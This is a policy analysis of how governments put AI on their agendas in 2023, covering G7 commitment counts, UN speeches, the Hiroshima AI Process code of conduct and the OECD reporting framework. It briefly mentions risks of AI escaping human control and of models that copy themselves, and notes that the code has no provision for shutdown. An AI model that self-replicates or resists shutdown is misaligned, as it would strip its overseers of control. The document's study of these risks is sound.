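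The number of countries that raised extreme risk depends on what qualifies. Diplo lists four under the heading "Existential threat?": Britain, Israel, Malta, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Malta should not be there. Diplo quotes Malta's remark that society can seem to have lost control of technology, but leaves out the part of the speech that argues against this fear.

On a strict reading, only Britain and Israel described AI escaping human control. Guterres came close when he said that generative AI might lead "into more danger than we can control", but he was not speaking for a government. A looser reading adds five more:

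- Monaco counted AI among existential threats.
- Saint Vincent and the Grenadines complained that the world was doing little about such threats, and named AI alongside climate change and nuclear weapons.
- Singapore feared that AI in conflicts would make nuclear escalation more likely.
- Somalia called the threats from AI "terrifying".
- The United States spoke of protecting citizens from AI's "most profound risk", without saying what it was.

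That gives between two and seven governments, or 5 to 18 percent of the 39 speeches and 1 to 4 percent of everyone who spoke in the debate. Many more governments talked about AI in 2023 than in 2022, but few of them discussed the dangers that had led Britain to call a summit.

### Promises at G7 summits

The G7 Research Group counts the commitments in G7 leaders' documents and assigns each one to a subject. Bitter (2026) wrote in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the digital share of these commitments had grown at every summit since 2009, reaching 47 percent at Kananaskis, Canada, in 2025, but fell at Evian in 2026.

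The 47 percent figure is correct, but the claim of steady growth before it is wrong. The table draws on two papers by Kirton. "Digital" includes AI and, in 2025, quantum technologies.

| Summit | All commitments | Digital | Digital share | AI alone | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 315 | 24 | 8% | 24 | 8% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 653 | 54 | 8% | 6 | 1% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 465 | 33 | 7% | 25 | 5% |
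| Kananaskis, 2025 | 148 | 70 | 47% | 48 | 32% |
| Evian, 2026 | 172 | 10 | 6% | 0 | 0% |

The digital share of commitments was about the same in 2018, 2023 and 2024, then rose almost sevenfold in 2025, although the number of digital commitments only doubled. The rest of the rise came from the leaders making far fewer commitments on everything else. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, put the fall in total commitments at 68 percent. If the leaders had made as many commitments in 2025 as in 2024, the 70 digital ones would have been 15 percent of the total. Of those 70, 22 were about quantum technologies, not AI.

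Percentages of text can also mislead, because a subject's share can rise while the number of words on it falls. *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* (Scott, 2026) reports that digital subjects took up 13 percent of the leaders' text in 2023 and 43 percent in 2025, but the number of words on them fell from 3,927 to 2,157. The count of UN speakers who mention AI is safer in this respect, because a speaker can mention AI without dropping another subject.

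Bitter attributes the lower share of digital commitments at Evian mainly to the large total number of commitments and to wars and economic troubles. The total can't explain much of the drop, since it rose by only 16 percent while digital commitments fell from 70 to 10. All ten were about protecting children online.

Even the zero for AI is debatable. Bitter quotes passages from the Evian documents in which the leaders agreed to common standards for assessing AI models and asked a group of cybersecurity experts to share information about frontier models. Kirton found no AI commitments beyond those on children's safety, presumably because he had assigned these passages to other subjects. The totals alone don't show that the documents mention frontier models.

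The totals are also unstable. Scott counts 37 digital commitments at Hiroshima, while Kirton counts 54. Kirton counted 182 commitments at Evian the day after the summit, but 172 six weeks later. The count depends heavily on how a researcher divides a sentence into commitments. The leaders' promise at Charlevoix to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in AI counted as three commitments, while in 2025 "We will power AI now and into the future" counted as one.

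Counting commitments also gives each one equal weight. The Hiroshima summit made six on AI, far fewer than Apulia or Charlevoix, but one of them was the instruction to ministers that led to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The counts therefore clearly understate Hiroshima's importance for AI relative to the other two summits.

A count of AI commitments also does not measure concern about AI's dangers. Kirton classified 21 of the 24 commitments made at Charlevoix as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the 2025 statement on AI. Some of those eight did little more than call for AI to be "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". The G7 counts show only that the leaders made many promises on AI in 2024 and 2025, after almost none between 2019 and 2022.

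### From speeches to proposals

Speeches commit governments to little. For 2025, Diplo also listed what speakers proposed or promised, which allows a rough comparison between the topics they discussed and the actions they put forward. AI and digital issues made up 23 percent of the arguments, but only three of the 54 proposals by individual countries involved AI. The United States wanted to use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, Britain wanted to use it to fight fraud, and Slovakia announced a summit on education and AI. None of the three would have limited what AI developers could build. Diplo did find wider support for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but the General Assembly had already agreed to create both the month before.

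## Why did AI reach heads of government in 2023?

ChatGPT best explains why AI reached heads of government in 2023 and not several years earlier. It does not explain why the G7 started with copyright and disinformation while Britain called a summit on catastrophic risk. Warnings from scientists and company heads better explain Britain's choice. Japan and Britain also had their own reasons for wanting to lead, and both chaired important bodies that year. Earlier work on AI principles sped up parts of the response, but leaders had made little use of it in the preceding years.

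| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | Open letter calls for a six-month pause |
| 29 March | Britain publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
| 10 April | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Japan's prime minister |
| 19 April | Japan's prime minister says the G7 leaders will discuss ChatGPT |
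| 19–21 May | G7 summit at Hiroshima |
| 24 May | Britain's prime minister meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May | Scientists and company heads publish the extinction statement |
| June | Britain announces its summit; Guterres backs the idea of an AI agency |
| 18 July | Security Council meets on AI |
| September | 39 speakers mention AI in the General Debate |
| October | Guterres appoints his advisory body; the G7 publishes its code; President Biden signs an order on AI |
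| 1–2 November | Bletchley Park summit |
| December | G7 leaders endorse the results of the Hiroshima AI Process |

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Several of the people who put AI on the agenda mentioned ChatGPT or generative AI when they did so. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, told newspaper executives in April that the G7 leaders would discuss ChatGPT. "International rules need to be created," he said (BusinessWorld, 2023). Guterres told the Security Council that he had followed AI for some time but that generative AI had left him "shocked and impressed", and he noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). Before the meeting, Barbara Woodward, Britain's ambassador to the UN, circulated a concept note that named ChatGPT and described a shift from AI built for specific tasks to models that can do many (*Letter dated 14 July 2023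 from the Permanent Representative*).

Leaders also saw what AI could do with their faces and voices. Kishida heard an AI expert speak in a clone of the prime minister's voice, as Sim (2023) reported in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*. Biden saw fake images of himself and his dog, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told an interviewer that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", according to Fortune (2023). Guterres watched an AI-generated version of himself give a speech in flawless Chinese, which he does not speak.

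These stories show what impressed leaders, but not necessarily what made them act. Kishida's demonstration took place on 9 May, almost three weeks after he announced that ChatGPT was on the agenda. Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which came out in July. But Reed said in another Fortune (2023) article that Biden's executive order was months in the making and that he was alarmed before he saw the film.

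GPT-3 suggests that a technical advance was not enough to get heads of government to take up AI. OpenAI released this language model in June 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, which was more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. Neither the UN nor the G7 responded. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), Britain's 2021 national AI strategy was still mostly about matters such as bias, transparency and jobs, with a section at the end proposing future work on catastrophic risks.

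Anyone could try ChatGPT for free, whereas few people outside the field ever used GPT-3, because OpenAI at first admitted only developers from a waiting list. Yet ChatGPT was arguably the smaller technical step, since it ran on a descendant of GPT-3 closely related to models that developers could already use. This suggests that public experience of AI did more to draw leaders' attention than a jump in what AI could do. Other differences may also have contributed. The pandemic took up leaders' time in 2020 and 2021, no heads of AI companies were touring capitals then to ask for regulation, and GPT-4 followed ChatGPT within four months.

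ChatGPT did not immediately change every government's policy. In a March 2023 white paper, four months after ChatGPT's release, British ministers wrote that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such chatbots. About ten weeks later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, so something after the white paper must have contributed to the change.

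### Warnings from scientists and company heads

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the March letter. The letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for new regulators, certification and liability for harm. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google so he could speak freely.

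No government imposed a pause. The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, responded, "If we stop, guess who is not going to stop?" He meant potential adversaries overseas, according to Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*. But in Britain, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in Parliament when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. That summer, the government put Hogarth in charge of its AI taskforce.

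The extinction statement had a clearer effect on what leaders said. On 12 June, Guterres told reporters that the alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", and that the world must take their warnings seriously, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. In a speech that month, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about the most extreme risks. But the extinction statement came out nine days after the Hiroshima summit ended, so it cannot explain why the G7 took up AI.

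Company heads also spoke to leaders directly. Altman met Kishida in April, testified to the US Congress in May and joined a meeting of Guterres's senior managers. Altman proposed an international AI watchdog while on a world tour, according to Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). Guterres said he would favour an agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, though only member states could create one.

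On 24 May, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak in Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration came out six days after the meeting, so either Sunak knew of it in advance or TIME's two sources misremembered the order of events.

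It is also unclear whose idea the summit was. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three executives argued that Britain could lead one, but in TIME's account Sunak invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. In April 2023, EU lawmakers had called for a similar summit of world leaders, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee had proposed one in London.

Company lobbying explains less in Japan's case. When Altman met Kishida, they discussed risks including privacy and copyright infringement, according to Arab News (2023). ANI reported the same day that the G7's digital ministers were already expected to discuss AI's dangers later that month.

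Earlier warnings about AI had not moved governments. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger that year. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". In 2019 British Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy immediately followed. By 2023 the heads of the companies building the technology were among those giving warnings, and the people hearing them could try it for themselves.

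Not everyone trusted those warnings, so officials were choosing which experts to listen to. Guterres said that developers were calling for regulation but that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean". Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2025) that the launch of ChatGPT helped to concentrate power further in large technology companies. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, some AI researchers, including Timnit Gebru, strongly criticised the focus on long-term risk.

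### Governments seeking influence

Japan wanted to set rules for AI while encouraging its commercial use. On 25 April Kishida said that Japan supported industrial uses of generative AI, according to Reuters' *Japan supports industrial use of generative AI, PM says* (2023). Altman was considering opening an office there. An aide later recalled that Kishida thought a "guard rail" against the risks was necessary. Kishida assigned his special adviser Hideki Murai to coordinate the ministries involved, according to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting*. Natorski credits the G7's progress on AI to the countries that held its presidency, including Japan.

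Sunak said publicly that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and the government described the country as "well placed to lead" in its statement with the three executives. He also needed economic growth and hoped technology would supply it. In an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, said his country would use its July presidency of the Security Council to rally cooperation on future technologies.

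But the same countries had held the same positions before ChatGPT with much less to show for it:

- Japan had promoted AI principles as G7 host in 2016, and the leaders made no commitments on AI.
- Britain hosted the G7 in 2021, and AI got one sentence.
- Britain also chaired the Security Council about 15 months before its July 2023 presidency, and chose sexual violence in conflict and the pandemic in war zones as its main themes.

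Ambition therefore helps explain who acted and where, but not why they acted in 2023. Canada is a partial exception because it got a leaders' declaration on AI at Charlevoix in 2018 without any comparable public shock.

The EU's AI Act is a weaker explanation. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, but it did not bring AI to the top of the G7's agenda that year or the next. The European Parliament added general-purpose systems to its version in June 2023, so the EU was also adapting to the new technology. The Act gave the EU a position to defend at Hiroshima, but in the statements above, Kishida, Sunak and Guterres did not cite it as their reason for acting.

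Rivalry between the United States and China also predates ChatGPT. The American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before the chatbot's release. Rivalry can discourage cooperation, as Sherman's reply to the pause letter suggests, but it also gives governments a reason to offer competing plans. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, partly as an alternative to the American approach and its export controls, according to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024). Allies competed too, and Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that the United States was reluctant to let Britain take the lead at Bletchley.

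### Earlier groundwork

Governments could build on existing institutions and initiatives. After the G7 leaders asked in May 2023 for a quick review of generative AI, the OECD sent their governments a questionnaire and used the answers to help structure the talks, according to the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. At the Security Council, Britain's foreign secretary listed eight existing forums and initiatives his government wanted to build on. The United Arab Emirates reminded members that it and Switzerland had proposed what became the UN's 2018 panel on digital cooperation.

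This groundwork was not always necessary. Britain organised the Bletchley summit in about five months, although there had been no earlier summit of its kind, and modelled its AI taskforce on its COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. The groundwork also does not explain the timing, because the OECD's principles, the Global Partnership on AI and UNESCO's recommendation all existed in 2022, when the G7 leaders made no commitments on AI.

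### Kingdon's theory of agenda-setting

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory in the 1980s to explain why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (Martino et al., 2026) applies the theory to age ratings for songs. The paper describes three largely independent streams: problems that people want solved, policy proposals, and politics, such as elections and public demand. When the streams come together, a "policy window" opens, and people whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs can use it to promote their proposals.

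Applied to AI, the theory accounts fairly well for earlier failures:

| Case | Problem the public recognised | Proposal | Political sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takamatsu, 2016 | None | Japan's eight principles | Japan, as G7 host | One paragraph from ministers |
| Lords committee, 2018 | Social media and data | A London summit on AI ethics | None until 2023 | No summit for five years |
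| Johnson's speech, 2019 | None | None | A prime minister | No immediate policy |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Little known outside the field | OECD principles | Leaders busy with the pandemic | No response |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Familiar to millions | A summit, an agency, a code of conduct | Kishida, Sunak, Guterres | Leaders took up AI |

The theory fits less well in two respects. First, the streams were not very independent in 2023, because the company that released ChatGPT also proposed an international agency and sent its chief executive to persuade leaders. Second, a determined host got AI onto the leaders' agenda at Charlevoix without much public alarm. It is also easy to find three streams after the event, but no one in 2022 could have used the theory to predict that a chatbot would succeed where GPT-3 had failed.

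The idea that policy windows close is more useful. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) recalls that organisations worried about frontier AI saw a policy window after ChatGPT and worked hard to use it. Two years later, he thought the window had been too small for their ambitions.

### How far did the framing move?

*Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) notes that Kingdon's framework also depends on ambiguity. People can define the same development as several different problems, as governments did with generative AI.

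Britain moved furthest towards safety. Its government first announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to secure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage AI adoption. It then shifted the group towards safety, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and, that November, turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. In her July concept note, Woodward described "AI frontier risks" that included cyberattacks, biosecurity and the design of weapons of mass destruction. She also mentioned experts' warnings that more general AI, not yet developed, could endanger humanity.

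Some of this vocabulary was already common among AI companies and researchers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed a Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, was lead author of a paper that year on regulating frontier AI. According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), mentions of safety in OpenAI's web texts rose fivefold in 2023–2024, while ethics was never an organising theme. Governments and companies changed their language at about the same time, so the timing does not prove that one copied the other.

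Guterres added the new fears to his old ones. In June 2023, at a press conference he had called to discuss hate and lies online, he warned against creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control", but he also said that future catastrophes should not distract from harm already happening. The G7 leaders at Hiroshima planned talks on copyright and disinformation, which were familiar concerns in new forms. The EU's AI Act kept its older structure of sorting systems by level of risk, and *AI Safety* (2024), a critical essay on the trend, found the Act's tone distinctly different from that of the safety summit.

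Outside the richest countries, the framing often changed little. China's ambassador spoke to the Security Council about privacy, false information, inequality and jobs, as well as misuse by terrorists. Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, said in September 2023 that the biggest issue for countries like his was whether they could use AI to improve their economies at the same pace as the West, according to Peltz. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) reports that African governments' safety concerns in 2026 were still mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Morocco had emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country.

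## What did the G7 agree in the Hiroshima AI Process?

The G7 governments agreed two voluntary texts in 2023: guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. Neither carries penalties. The code covers dangers that earlier G7 texts on AI had left out, such as models that copy themselves or help people build weapons. Since 2025 organisations have been able to publish reports through the OECD on how they follow the code, and 44 had done so by 19 November 2026. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Meta, Mistral or xAI. There is some evidence that writing a report helps a company organise its own work, but little evidence that the code has changed how anyone builds AI.

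### From Takasaki to the December framework

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, at the end of April 2023, three weeks before the leaders' summit. Most of the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) deals with data flows, networks and internet governance. AI comes near the end, with only one paragraph on generative AI. In that paragraph, the ministers recognised a need to take stock of the technology "in the near term" and planned talks on governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

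The ministers also agreed that AI rules should depend on the level of risk, and that members could use different laws and tools as long as these worked together. The second point made the rest of the process possible, because the EU was writing a binding law while Britain had just called regulation of foundation models premature. A text that required either approach would have failed.

At Hiroshima in May, the leaders adopted the ministers' list of topics almost unchanged but wanted faster work. They saw a need to take stock "immediately" (Gulf Today, *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence*, 2023), but they did not ask for a code of conduct.

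The OECD then surveyed the G7 governments and described the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. When the G7 ministers (2023) met online on 7 September, they summarised the main concerns, without ranking them, as transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. The governments also hoped for higher productivity, better healthcare and help with climate change.

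At the same meeting, the ministers called a code of conduct for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and published ten draft principles on which to base it. The leaders released the finished code on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. Its headings follow the September draft closely, with a few changes:

| Subject | Draft, 7 September | Code, 30 October |
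|---|---|---|
| Testing | Safety measures before deployment | Measures throughout development and deployment |
| Misuse after release | Not in the principle | Identify and mitigate it "where appropriate" |
| Watermarking | Develop and deploy it | Develop and deploy it "where technically feasible" |
| Technical standards | Align with them | Adopt them "where appropriate" |
| Personal data and copyright | No principle of their own | An eleventh action |

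Under the changes, developers had more to do on testing, misuse and data, but more freedom to decide for themselves on watermarking and standards.

The biggest addition was a list of specific risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models, none of which appears in the ministers' September statement. The list was probably based partly on voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made at the White House in July. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by the American developer Inflection AI, describes the code as building on those commitments and extending them beyond the United States.

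In their October statement, the G7 leaders (2023) called on developers to commit to the code and gave ministers until the end of the year to finish a wider framework. The ministers agreed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it five days later. It has four parts:

- the OECD's report on generative AI
- guiding principles for all "AI actors", including those who deploy and use AI
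- the code of conduct for developers
- joint projects on tools and good practice.

The October version of the principles had 11 points and applied only to developers. The December version has 12 and also encourages users to learn about risks such as disinformation. *The Gender Code* (2025), a paper on gender in global AI governance, notes that neither the principles nor the code mentions gender. At Charlevoix in 2018, the involvement of women had been one of the leaders' main themes.

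### What developers should do under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI* contains 11 actions. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but sets no threshold of computing power or ability, so each developer decides whether its systems count. Companies, universities and public bodies can endorse it. Under the code, developers should match their efforts to the level of risk.

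**Testing (action 1).** Developers should look for risks before they release a system and at several later points. They should use both their own staff and independent outsiders, and methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave dangerously. They should test in secure environments and keep records of data and decisions so that others can trace what they did. The code lists seven kinds of risk to consider:

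- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including easier access for groups that are not states
- cyberattacks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- harm to health or safety, for example from AI that controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
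- threats to democracy and human rights, including disinformation
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community.

This is far more specific than anything the G7 had agreed on AI before, but developers promise only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". The code does not specify who counts as an independent tester, or how bad a result has to be before a company should delay a release. Its preamble rules out systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it does not define "substantial", and only the developer applies the test.

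The code also leaves out Japan's earlier principle of controllability. It has no advice on disconnecting a system or shutting it down, even though it lists self-replication as a risk.

**Monitoring and sharing information (actions 2 and 4).** After release, developers should watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and fix what they find. The G7 encourages them to pay outsiders who report problems. Developers should also share safety information with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society, including test reports and details of attempts to get around safeguards. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an office to receive the report. Companies may hold back information to protect their intellectual property.

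**Public reporting (actions 3 and 5).** Developers should publish a report on every "significant" new release, with details of safety tests, red-teaming results, the system's limits and its likely effects on society. They should also publish their policies for managing risk and train staff to follow them. Each company decides which of its releases are significant. Companies don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally, however capable those models are.

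**Security (action 6).** This is one of the firmer actions. Developers should protect a model's weights, or parameters, against theft and unauthorised release by limiting who can access them, guarding against disloyal employees and reviewing their defences regularly. But the code only calls for security "appropriate to the relevant circumstances", and the right level of protection against ordinary criminals differs from the level needed against a foreign intelligence service.

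**Labelling (action 7).** People should be able to recognise AI-made content through watermarks or other techniques. The label should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. Developers should try to provide tools for checking whether their system made a particular item.

**Research and purpose (actions 8 and 9).** Developers should prioritize safety research and AI that helps in areas such as climate change, health and education. The actions set no minimum for money or staff, so a company could claim to follow action 8 whether it spent 1 percent or 30 percent of its research budget on safety.

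In actions 10 and 11 of the code of conduct, the G7 encourages developers to help write international technical standards, check training data for harmful bias, and respect privacy and copyright. The code calls for "appropriate safeguards" on copyright but doesn't say whether a company needs permission to train on protected work, which was the main dispute between AI companies and artists.

The phrase "where appropriate" appears seven times in the code. Some flexibility is reasonable in guidance meant for small research laboratories as well as Google, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken the code unless it did very little to follow it.

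### The Friends Group and the reporting framework

The G7 wanted support from other countries and a way to track what companies did. To build that support, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the group had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, and 38 companies and organisations belonged to an associated Partners' Community. The group has met twice in person, both times in Tokyo, and adopted an action plan at the second meeting. Governments join by supporting the process, so the group's size is better evidence of Japan's diplomatic reach than of any change in national policy.

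In the code, the G7 leaders had promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms". Italy took this up during its G7 presidency. At Trento in March 2024, ministers gave the OECD the job of designing a voluntary system for companies, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft that summer. The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had pledged to use it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, and all of them did, though Amazon took until October.

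An organisation fills in a questionnaire with 39 questions in seven sections, which cover roughly the same topics as the code's 11 actions. Answers can be any length. The OECD publishes them in full and invites the organisation to update them every year. On its page of submitted reports, the OECD warns readers that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and that taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code.

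### Who has reported and who has not

The first 19 reporters, which the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists, were a mixed group:

- **From the United States:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and a small research and education business called West Lake.
- **From Japan:** Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank.
- **From elsewhere:** AI21 Labs (Israel), Data Privacy and AI and KYP.ai (both Germany), MGOIT (Romania), TELUS (Canada) and Fayston Preparatory School, a school in South Korea.

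Six more followed in 2025: TELUS Digital, Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys. The OECD's list shows what happened next:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 25 | 35 |
| From organisations new to the framework | 25 | 19 |
| From Japan | 9 | 8 |
| From the United States | 7 | 7 |
| From Canada | 2 | 4 |
| From France | 0 | 10 |
| From Britain or Italy | 0 | 0 |
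| From other countries | 7 | 6 |

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, reported again in 2026. The other nine, among them Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had not yet done so. More than half of the newcomers were French, in the year France held the G7 presidency. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the only newcomer well known for building large language models.

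The framework has grown because it is open to organisations other than the developers of the most advanced AI models, for whom the G7 wrote the code. Most of the organisations now reporting do not build such models. The first version already accepted almost anyone, because it defined an "advanced" AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which describes nearly all AI. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version 2.0 to attract small companies and those that use AI without developing it, and said that more than 50 companies had pledged to report.

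Some companies that build advanced AI systems, including Meta, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, have not filed reports. Meta and Mistral both helped to shape the questionnaire, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have not filed reports either, but the original rules excluded them. Participants had to come from countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had signed up to the OECD's AI principles.

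The gaps matter because the missing companies include some with poor safety records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ranked Mistral last. A voluntary system tends to attract companies that already have something to show, so it often reveals little about the companies that outsiders most need information on.

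### What the studies of the reports found

Three groups have studied the reports. The OECD analysed the first 20. Ema and two colleagues at Japanese universities interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and carried out interviews. They also sought out people who had not reported or hardly knew the framework, which makes their study the most useful of the three for judging it.

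The OECD gives the most favourable account. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of its analysis, reports that large technology companies have more advanced ways of testing for society-wide risks. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they would add safeguards. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly shared safety information through contracts, which the public cannot see. Engagement with civil society was weaker than with universities and governments.

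Bogen and colleagues were more critical of the reports' contents, finding most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly distinguish current practices from plans. This was partly because many questions took the form "does your organisation do this?", which a company could answer truthfully without explaining how.

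The reports are also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. The shortest report was nine pages, Anthropic's was ten, and Microsoft's was the longest at 60. TELUS Digital's report was the second longest, at 43 pages, although the company marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

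A report's length is a poor guide to its openness, since a short report can link to long documents. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on these links. But if a company changes or deletes a linked page, readers can no longer use the report to see how the company's practices have developed. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some of the leading model developers, which have the most staff to answer questions and face the most public scrutiny, gave some of the less detailed answers and pointed to documents they had published on their own terms.

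Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had written their reports for the G7 and the OECD, and others for regulators, business customers, the public or their own staff. Many had found the questions unclear. When the researchers showed a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly, and the researchers came to agree that simple rankings could discourage companies from taking part. They may be right, but if so, the framework can't put much pressure on companies that do badly.

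### One action in practice: labelling images

Outsiders can check compliance with Action 7, on labelling AI-generated content, more easily than with most of the other actions, because anyone can examine an image file. OpenAI's public account of its practice in 2025 shows that a company can follow the action and still leave much undone.

OpenAI stated that images made with ChatGPT carried C2PA metadata, a standard format for recording where a file came from. It said people could detect the metadata "unless it has been removed either accidentally or intentionally" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking*, 2025). A screenshot, for instance, does not carry the metadata. The institute recorded OpenAI's use of metadata as no watermarking.

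The action calls for "reliable" mechanisms, and a label that disappears so easily is not very reliable. But the action also allows "other techniques" besides watermarks, and applies only "where technically feasible". OpenAI could therefore fairly report that it labelled its images, though a critic could fairly object that labels matter most when someone wants to deceive, and that this label fails in those cases.

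Google's SynthID system instead puts a pattern into the image itself, so the mark does not depend on metadata. This made Google's label more durable than OpenAI's, but it was harder for the public to check because access to the online detector was limited at the time. The code has no rule on whether durability or ease of checking matters more.

Meta had never filed a report, yet it was putting visible labels, invisible watermarks and metadata on photorealistic images made with Meta AI. So the OECD's list of companies that filed reports does not prove which companies follow the code and which ignore it. In the first 20 reports, the OECD found that most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only some larger ones were trying out watermarks and similar tools.

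### Has the code made a difference?

Critics usually object that the code is voluntary, that companies report on themselves, that nobody checks the reports, and that the wording is loose enough to fit almost any practice. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI, calls the reporting framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community and welcomed the first reports, but it told the G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments could not protect human rights and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law.

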